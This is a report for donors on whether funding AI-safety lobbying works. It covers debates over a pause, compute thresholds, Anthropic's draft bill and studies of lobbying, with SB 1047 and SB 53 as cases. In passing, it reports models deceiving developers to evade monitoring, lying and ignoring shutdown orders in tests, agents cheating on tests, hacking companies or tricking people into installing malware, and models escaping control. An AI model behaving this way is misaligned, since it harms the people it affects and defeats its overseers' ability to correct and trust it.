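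Alexander prefers Plan A but wants to keep Plan C as a backup. He objects to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that careful companies must stop now even if their rivals carry on. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described the dispute in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, as a choice between persuading developers to stop and keeping the most responsible ones in the lead.

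Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He has also helped choose grants for Tallinn's fund, so his views can affect where money goes. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defended a more limited version, in which one company pauses, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Buterin (2026), the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, also rejects Plan C and argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that in practice it amounts to a nationalist race to build powerful AI first.

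These positions lead to different grants. Alexander says that Plan A benefits from public awareness, educated politicians and technology for checking that countries obey a treaty, while Plan C benefits from safety research and from keeping careful companies well ahead. The table shows how this applies to the choices donors face.

| Possible grant | Donor who wants development to stop now | Donor who wants to keep Plan C available |
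|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for a global pause | A high priority | Useful, unless they slow only the careful companies |
| Campaigns urging staff to leave AI companies | Useful | Harmful if the careful companies lose their best safety staff |
| Technology for checking a treaty | Essential | Useful for the preferred plan |
| Safety research | Useful, but no reason to keep building | Essential, because the leader must use its lead well |
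| Public First's election work | Doubtful, because of its ties to Anthropic | Attractive if it wins rules that bind careless companies |

The two camps still agree on a good deal. Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, a position he repeated in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they seem. Both camps could fund lobbying on chip export controls, which slow foreign competitors, making it easier for American companies to pause without losing their lead.

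They may disagree more about how precise a law has to be. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too little regulation is far more dangerous than too much, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI down. This implies a small value for h, the harm from a bad law in the earlier formula. If h is 0.5, a campaign is worth funding, before counting backlash, when the law has more than about a 33 per cent chance of being good. If h is 0.1, that threshold falls to about 9 per cent. A Plan C donor would set h higher, because a law that slowed only the careful companies could let a careless one take the lead.

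Many donors who will soon enter the field own shares in Anthropic. They stand to gain if the company stays ahead, so they have good reason to test their case for Plan C on someone with no stake in the company.

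## Does the field know enough about good policy to lobby for it now?

A donor who pays for lobbying has to know which laws to ask for, and for several years the largest AI safety funder doubted that anyone did. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He also couldn't tell whether faster AI development would be better or worse. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder doesn't know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

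Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm can make a promising one look poor. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 units of benefit and otherwise does almost nothing, so its expected benefit is about 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 30 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected benefit falls to about 10 units, or $100,000 per unit, even though it is still more likely to help than to harm.

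He did think foundations could help change the law when the goal was clear. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of its nuclear weapons. The researchers presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Ash Carter, one of the researchers, helped draft the law that followed. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Hardly anyone doubted that having fewer unguarded warheads would be safer, but AI policy had no goal that clear.

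In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm, possibly less than there had been a few years earlier. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, sent to 229 specialists in late 2022, asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals.

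### Twelve tentative ideas

By April 2023, Muehlhauser was ready to name some policies. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), he wrote that much had changed, and that ambitious regulation was justified when half of the experts answering a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. He added that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was ready to implement, and that any of them could turn out to be harmful.

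Three of them have had very different histories.

- **Export controls on models.** Muehlhauser suggested restricting exports of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as $1 billion could then buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a narrower rule covering the weights (the files that hold a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply.
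- **Incident reporting.** California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report major incidents since January 2026. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would define such incidents for the whole country. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.
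- **Licences to develop frontier models.** Congress has never required one. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The government is therefore exercising something like a licensing power without published rules.

These outcomes are weak evidence of whether the ideas were good, because the export rule never took effect and SB 53 has applied for less than a year.

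### What can go wrong with an early law

Muehlhauser's list also shows why a donor might wait. In 2022 he weakly favoured federal subsidies for chip factories and AI research, and Congress then passed the CHIPS Act, which provided about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry. A year after stating that view, he weakly expected such subsidies to do harm, partly because they could bring powerful AI sooner, and he said further analysis might change his mind again. A donor who shared his earlier view and lobbied for the law would have helped to pass subsidies that Muehlhauser came to doubt within a year.

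The harm from such a mistake depends on whether Congress can correct it. Suppose, for illustration, that over a ten-year period a good law does 1 unit of good a year, a bad one does 0.5 units of harm a year, and the donor is 60 per cent confident that the current proposal is good.

| Choice | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pass the law now, and Congress never revises it | 4 |
| Pass it now, and Congress corrects it after two years if it is bad | 8.8 |
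| Wait two years, then certainly pass a good law | 8 |
| Wait two years, then have an even chance of passing a good law | 4 |

Waiting is much better than passing a law that nobody can fix, but slightly worse than passing one that Congress will revise. Waiting also loses its advantage if the political opportunity may not last. The calculation assumes that the field would learn which law is good in two more years, though by Muehlhauser's account it had not learned this in the previous decade.

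A bad law can also give false assurance. Suppose a law requires annual audits, but the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan would pass, and officials might then worry about it less. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) saw a related problem in OpenAI's June 2026 framework, which set out the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger or the institutions that would do the measuring. If Congress passed something like it, state laws could lose force before anyone had a working test to replace them.

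Finally, a clumsy law gives opponents an example to use against the next one. If the first federal AI law burdened harmless models and missed a dangerous one, legislators might conclude that Congress can't regulate AI sensibly.

### The case of computing thresholds

Rules based on the computing power used in training illustrate all of these problems. They apply to a model if its training took more than a set number of floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimals. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the seconds they run.

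A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, the level in California's SB 53 and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

Regulators liked this measure because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. More computing had also reliably produced more capable models. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

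The link between computing and ability has since weakened, partly because developers now get large gains from later stages of training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Outside estimates suggest that its underlying model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third of the European threshold. Yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek said the computing for the added reasoning training cost about $294,000.

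SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later training towards the total. Even with that training included, R1 was well below the threshold. Counting operations also doesn't capture what a small model gains by training on a larger model's answers.

Training thresholds also leave out the computing a model does when people use it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. A customer who lets it work 100 times longer on a difficult problem may get a much better answer, so the danger depends partly on how much computing the customer buys.

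Better training methods also make any fixed computing threshold out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2027.

Companies and legislators still use thresholds. A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development, Quartz (2026) reported. The financial tests exempt small companies, but the rules would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, even if a company as rich as Google built it.

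A law could instead use a model's measured abilities as the trigger, which would fit the danger better. But it would need reliable tests, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of the necessary methods don't exist yet. A practical compromise is to use the amount of computing to decide which models get a closer look, and to let an agency change the threshold. The European Commission can already adjust its threshold and designate models below it. Green-Lowe's model bill would have created an office to update the technical thresholds, with ways to correct them when they covered too many models or too few.

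Green-Lowe also argues, probably correctly, that waiting won't produce a lasting threshold, because AI will change even faster in future. The history of thresholds is a good reason not to write a permanent number into a statute, but it doesn't justify postponing the statute. The field knows enough to ask for an adjustable rule, though how well the rule works will depend on the officials who adjust it.

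### Green-Lowe's answer to the doubters

Green-Lowe thinks a tentative attitude to AI regulation made sense when the field was new but no longer does. In 2025 he wrote that experts understand why training can give AI systems goals their developers didn't intend, and that in tests they have seen models lie and ignore orders to shut down. He thought the right amount of regulation was more than zero whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2047. He argued that anyone who disagrees should name a specific harm that regulation would cause.

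At a minimum, he wants developers to get someone else's approval, or at least a second opinion, before releasing a model that cost billions. This could come from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or a safety researcher with legal protection from retaliation. He estimates that his own group's stricter proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. By comparison, a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a billion lives is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million.

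This addresses worries about paperwork, but not Muehlhauser's question from 2020. If regulation has a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and the same chance of causing one, the expected benefit is zero, however little compliance costs. Green-Lowe separately addresses the possibility that regulation could cause a catastrophe. He doubts that companies would move abroad, since they have stayed in some of the most expensive cities in America and their staff wouldn't want to leave. That is a reasonable answer for modest rules, but less convincing for a law that slows American companies for years while Chinese ones continue.

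The funder also became less tentative. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen still described substantial uncertainty and disagreement among experts, but wrote that governments had many policy tools they "can and should use right now". Their examples of valuable proposals were SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Both would require large developers to adopt certain safety practices.

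A donor who waits for better policy ideas leaves the current system of federal interventions in place for the time being. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this system gives companies no due process and relies on legal powers that Congress never designed for AI and that may not survive a legal challenge.

### Policies without champions

Green-Lowe's strongest evidence that the field has enough ideas is a list of eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers proposed but nobody had drafted in full or promoted. They are:

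- a clause committing AI companies to share extreme profits
- an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on safety standards
- strict liability for harm caused by AI
- visas for AI researchers
- compulsory insurance
- federal grants for safety research
- an international crisis hotline
- monitoring of large clusters of chips
- limits on autonomous weapons
- industry standards
- access to models for outside researchers

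However, much of the missing work is research. Green-Lowe admits that his own group never decided how much insurance AI developers should have to carry. Someone would still have to work out the policy limits, which harms the insurance would cover, and how insurers would pay a very large claim. He also knew of no published estimate of the cost or time needed to build monitoring features into chips. Until someone does this research, lobbyists can't answer congressional aides' questions about these ideas.

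Not all supporters of the list think everything on it would help. One reader, who stressed that these were quick opinions from someone outside the profession, thought only four of the eleven items were clearly good: the profit clause, the antitrust waiver, the hotline and chip monitoring. The reader thought visas might help foreign spies, and insurance might make companies more careless because someone else would pay for the damage. Green-Lowe replied that the field should have many more ideas than draft bills, but shouldn't spend many times more effort on the ideas than on the drafting.

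His own experience suggests that drafting a bill is a good way to find out what the field doesn't know. When his group showed people its model bill, they often asked which department should run the new office. The obvious choice was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already wrote AI guidance, but its staff said that it wasn't a regulator and didn't want the job, so the group decided that the Commerce Department needed a new office. The group learned this by discussing a specific text with officials, and a literature review would probably have missed it.

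At least one neglected proposal has since gained government support. In 2026 the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Are the safe policies worth much?

People who disagree about AI often support the same few measures: making companies publish their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, giving government the staff to test models, and keeping advanced chips from smugglers. These would be useful whether the main danger is terrorism, foreign competition or loss of control, and they are unlikely to do much harm.

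Transparency laws and whistleblower protections may not do much good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains that the California law makes developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and the results of their assessments, and concludes that "mere transparency is insufficient". Suppose a company publishes an assessment showing that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If no official has the power to delay the release, the public will know about the danger but remain exposed to it. Whistleblower protection has the same limit, because an employee needs to be able to warn someone who has the power to act.

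The formula from earlier in this report, q × g − (1 − q) × h, can be used to compare a safe law with an ambitious one. Suppose the safe law has a 95 per cent chance of being good, with a benefit of 0.1 if it is good and a harm of 0.05 if it is bad. It is worth 0.0925 if it passes. An ambitious law with a 60 per cent chance of being good, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.5 is worth 0.4. A donor should then prefer to lobby for the safe law only if the same money would raise its chance of passing by more than about 4.3 times as much as it would raise the ambitious law's chance.

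But the safe law can also improve the ambitious one. If company reports taught legislators enough to raise the ambitious law's chance of being good from 60 to 70 per cent, its value would rise from 0.4 to 0.55. That gain of 0.15 is larger than the safe law's direct value. Transparency is therefore most valuable when someone will use the reports to write a stronger law, and it could do harm if companies cite it as a reason for Congress to do nothing more.

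Even modest-looking proposals need careful checking. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* found that some ideas that look excellent at first fail once someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and it recommended only two near-term policies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found four measures that keep appearing in state and foreign rules, including safety plans, publication of those plans, and risk assessments. This convergence makes the measures easier to pass, but it isn't good evidence that the measures work, because governments copy one another.

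### How far agreement reached in 2026

During 2026 AI companies began asking for more than transparency. In an essay that accompanied Anthropic's June framework, Amodei wrote that earlier measures were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. On 30 November he set out five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

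- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
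- A speed limit, possibly in the form of a waiting period, would stop a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on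 the result.

The word "imminent" could matter a lot. A model might teach someone to make a pathogen that kills thousands, but perhaps only after months of laboratory work. A company could argue in court that the risk wasn't imminent when it released the model, and the government would have to prove that it was.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July with four co-sponsors from both parties. He argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model and could leave Congress unwilling to pass a stronger bill. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise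 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft, saying it translated the June framework for a few congressional offices that had asked what it might look like as a bill. He said it left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become legal text. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but thought starting negotiations from such weak terms was a bad sign.

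Cimino's explanation supports the case for waiting, because one of the best-resourced organisations in the field could not yet say how to write into law a principle its chief executive believed in. The episode also supports the case for lobbying now, because critics raised their objections within days of having a text to criticise.

Others want governments to do more to slow AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Lifland (2026) went further and called for a pause in AI research and development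 as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

All these people agree that companies can't manage the danger without government involvement. The FRONTIER Act, the Anthropic draft and Amodei's principles also all include outside evaluation and some form of mandatory reporting. The table lists the main conflicts.

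| Question | More permissive answer | Stricter answer |
|---|---|---|
| When may the government block a model? | Anthropic's draft: only for an imminent risk above a set level | Amodei: for any unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined process |
| Who may evaluate models? | Anthropic's draft: evaluators who register with the government | Amodei: government agencies, or evaluators they license |
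| Should development stop? | Amodei: no, but it should slow down | Lifland: yes, as soon as possible |
| Is a deal with China necessary? | Amodei: it would help, but careful choices can make the risk very small | Lifland: probably, because the American lead is too short for the years of work needed |
| Should federal law override state laws? | Anthropic's draft: yes, some of them | Many safety groups: not in exchange for weak federal rules |

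A donor can pay lobbyists to ask for independent testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection without taking sides on a pause. Whether a testing law did any good would depend largely on the answers to the first two questions in the table, so those lobbyists also need people who can read a draft closely. The field has a goal but no agreed text for a pause or a speed limit. Donors who favour either could usefully fund drafting now, as well as campaigns.

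### Evidence from laws already in force

The best way to settle these arguments would be to study the laws that already apply. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

Incident reports are a good place to start. The state legislators' September letter mentions reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Researchers could find out which of these cases companies reported, how soon, and what officials did in response. If officials learned something new and acted on it, transparency is worth more than its critics think. A federal version of SB 53 would add little if officials learned about the cases from the news or could do nothing about them.

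A study of serious incidents could also test the computing thresholds by recording how much computation was used to train each model involved. If several dangerous models were trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, that would be strong evidence for a trigger based on abilities. If almost all the incidents involved models far above that threshold, the simple computing rule would look better than it does now.

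It will be harder to learn whether the laws made companies safer. Several large developers published safety plans before any law required it, so publishing plans now does not show that the laws made them safer. Researchers would have to look for changes that followed the law, such as a company delaying a release after an assessment, or a developer publishing a plan for the first time. They could also compare companies' compliance costs with Green-Lowe's estimate of $1 billion a year.

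Private foundations can pay for all of this because it is research. But if Congress takes up a frontier AI bill in early 2027, as Hashim expects, the results would have to arrive within months to affect it.

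## Does lobbying change legislation?

Even a donor who knows which law to ask for wastes money if lobbying doesn't change what legislators do. Political scientists and economists have studied lobbying for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. They have generally found that its effect is small, and larger for people trying to stop a law than for people trying to pass one.

### How often the richer side wins

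*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) tracked 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, chosen at random from those that Washington lobbyists were working on. The issues ranged from trade with China to hearing tests for babies. For each issue, the study grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side" and added up that side's money, lobbyists, members and campaign contributions.

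In one study, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 per cent of the time on the 64 issues where budgets could be compared. The side that gave more to election campaigns won 47 per cent of the time. Overall, resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Rich groups tend to attract rich opponents, and they often work alongside poor groups. When telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills, they paid for the whole campaign but recruited consumer groups to speak for it. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. On seven of those, the richer side defended existing policy, and it won six. On the other twelve, the richer side wanted change, and policy changed on five, about the same rate as for all 98 issues over four years.

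The president's position mattered more than money. In the researchers' statistical model, a side asking for change had a 24 per cent chance of getting at least some of it within two years if the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and a 6 per cent chance if it was. That side's chance was 17 per cent if its resources relative to its opponents' were at the 20th percentile, and 32 per cent if they were at the 80th. The advantage from greater resources had disappeared after four years.

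The study may understate the influence of money because existing policy already reflects decades of lobbying. It also leaves out proposals that never got far enough for anyone to lobby on them.

### Small effects and large returns

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) covers 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang tracked individual provisions instead of whole bills because Congress often drops a provision from one bill and passes it in another. For example, a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in 2007 and 2008.

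Kang estimated a model in which lobbying changes a policy's chance of becoming law like this:

chance with lobbying = (c + F) ÷ (1 + F + A)

Here c is the chance without any lobbying, F is the effect of the supporters' spending and A is the effect of the opponents' spending. F and A each equal a constant multiplied by the amount spent raised to the power 0.29, so doubling a lobbying budget increases its effect by only about 22 per cent. The constant is about 24 times larger for opponents than for supporters.

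The table applies this to one group that lobbies alone on one policy. The middle row is Kang's own calculation, and the other two use the same estimates.

| Spending on the policy | Gain if the group supports a policy that had no chance | Loss if the group opposes a policy that was certain to pass |
|---|---|---|
| $310,000 | 0.03 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| $3 million | 0.05 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
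| $100 million | 0.14 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

The first row is close to the roughly $292,000 that coal companies spent on an average policy they lobbied on. The last row is only a rough guide because it is far outside the range of the data.

Lobbying was still profitable. An average policy was worth more than $500 million to the industry group it affected, so even a tiny change in its chance of passing was valuable, and Kang estimated the average return at 137 to 152 per cent. A donor could reason in the same way. Green-Lowe estimated the value of a good AI law at about $1 trillion. If so, $3 million of lobbying that raised the law's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points would be worth $500 million.

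But such a small effect also makes the other risks of lobbying more important. If the effect is Kang's 0.05 percentage points, the harm from backlash in the earlier example of an advocacy grant would be about seven times the grant's benefit, even if the law was 70 per cent likely to be good.

Kang's estimates come from one industry in one Congress and don't cover lobbying over whether an idea gets into a bill. The gap between supporters and opponents also disappeared when Kang tried a different formula.

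Lobbying seems to have done more on the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, a very large bill that would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author used share prices to estimate which companies expected to gain or lose from it. They calculated that lobbying cut its chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The abstract on EPIC's *Ashwin Rode* page puts the expected cost to society at $60 billion. The expected winners spent more on lobbying, but the expected losers had more effect on the odds. The 13-point drop is the combined effect of all the companies that lobbied, so one donor's share of such a campaign would move the odds much less.

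### What meetings and briefings achieve

Campaign donors get meetings with more senior people in congressional offices. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called these members donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them constituents.

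A member of Congress or a chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5 per cent of the offices that were told about the donations, compared with 2.4 per cent of the rest. These percentages represent eight and three offices, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The chance of getting any meeting at all was similar, at 48 and 43 per cent.

The study did not establish whether better meetings change laws. Only nine more members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices, and the bill never came to a vote.

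In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether information from lobbyists changes legislators' positions. In a southern state, a volunteer advocate who was a disabled veteran briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about bills on veterans' affairs. A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of bills on which they received no briefing, 13.5 per cent of those the advocate explained and 26.7 per cent of those the staff member explained. These rates differed partly because the staff member happened to be assigned more popular bills. After allowing for that, the staff member's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, and the advocate's had no detectable effect.

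The same researchers ran three experiments in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to post on Twitter in support of student aid or building grants. In the first two, a college's lobbyist emailed more than 200 legislators and sent each a research summary on only one of the two programmes, chosen at random. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators and did not email another 100. Neither the summaries nor the emails had a detectable effect, but the tests were weak because almost no legislators in any group posted anything.

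The veterans experiment is evidence against Green-Lowe's view that congressional aides mainly lack time to understand good proposals. The legislators got the same explanation from both people but acted on it only when it came from someone inside the legislature. This is only one experiment in one state, but it favours fellowships that place experts inside government over paying outside lobbyists to give the same briefings.

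Lobbyists may also find it easier to move legislators whose voters already agree with them. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) compared the views of interest groups, members of Congress and voters on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. It found that lobbying had a small effect on votes and, on average, moved members towards the opinion of their districts. Groups don't have to report which members they lobby, so the researchers inferred this from the lobbyists' campaign donations. The finding is mildly encouraging for safety groups, since most Americans favour AI regulation.

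### Why it is easier to stop a law than to pass one

A bill in Congress normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, survive negotiations between the chambers and win the president's signature. Its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. A bill with a 70 per cent chance at each of five stages would have about a 17 per cent chance overall. Halving its chance at one stage would cut that to about 8 per cent, while raising its chance at one stage to 85 per cent would increase it only to about 20 per cent.

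Opponents also have an easier argument, because they can point to unknown consequences without proposing anything. Many bills die without any effort from opponents, since legislators have little time and ignore most proposals. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups lobbied against them. It didn't seem to win votes in committee, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

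Groups that want new laws need patience and allies in government. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues, and on 62 of them they found lobbying both before and after their initial two-year study period. Support from committee chairs or senior agency officials helped more consistently than money did. Policy changes were usually large, with 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones over four years. A donor who pays for one year of lobbying is therefore likely to see no change in policy, and will not be able to tell from this whether the work was good.

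### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first major test for AI safety groups. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it with its outside sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's outside sponsors are groups that champion it. Tallinn's fund has supported the Action Fund and Encode. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

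Company pressure weakened California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly through amendments that Anthropic requested. Anthropic then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly still passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Lobbying may have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but he had other reasons. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them for risky purposes. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed it. California also depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue. Newsom did support some AI regulation, and signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that season.

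The safety groups can claim some credit for getting a bill through both chambers despite opposition from the largest companies. Polls commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, showed public support, and Wiener, an experienced legislator, might have found other backers. But few other groups were asking for a law on catastrophic risk in 2024, so without the safety groups there might well have been no such bill.

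### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Large technology companies, investors and the Trump administration supported the ban. This time the safety groups were defending existing policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode had powerful allies when they lobbied against the ban. Child safety groups and unions also lobbied against it, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected because it would have taken away their own powers. Amodei wrote against it in the *New York Times*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She agreed on a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, and then withdrew from it.

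The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. If every Democrat voted to remove it, the opponents needed only four Republican votes. In a contest that close, a modest amount of lobbying could have decided the outcome, but so could the governors, the child safety groups or Blackburn alone. Safety donors paid for an unknown share of a successful alliance.

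### SB 53

Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, along with its whistleblower protections, but dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project.

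After vetoing SB 1047, the governor himself appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report prepared the way for SB 53 by recommending transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before he signed it. Technology trade groups still opposed it, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, but the companies fought it less hard than they had fought SB 1047. Several of them already published safety plans, so the law would require few changes from them.

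The safety groups' work probably mattered most at the beginning, when their defeat in 2024 led to the governor's report. The moratorium's removal mattered too, because Congress would otherwise have made the new law unenforceable. The groups' lobbying in the last few weeks probably changed little, since the governor's own experts had recommended most of what the bill contained.

### The GAIN AI Act

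Safety groups also supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren. It would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final version in December.

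Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, lobbied against it. The company spent $4.95 million on lobbying in 2025, about seven times as much as in 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and senators during the negotiations. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, supported the bill, and each has a larger lobbying budget than Nvidia.

Trump's position explains the outcome at least as well as lobbying does. His AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill, and within days of the final text Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. Negotiators also left out another disputed proposal, House Republican leaders' new attempt to override state AI laws, so they may have been removing whatever could delay a bill that Congress has to pass every year.

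### The executive order and New York's RAISE Act

Supporters of preemption failed twice in Congress, then turned to the president. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also put some states' broadband grants at risk. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

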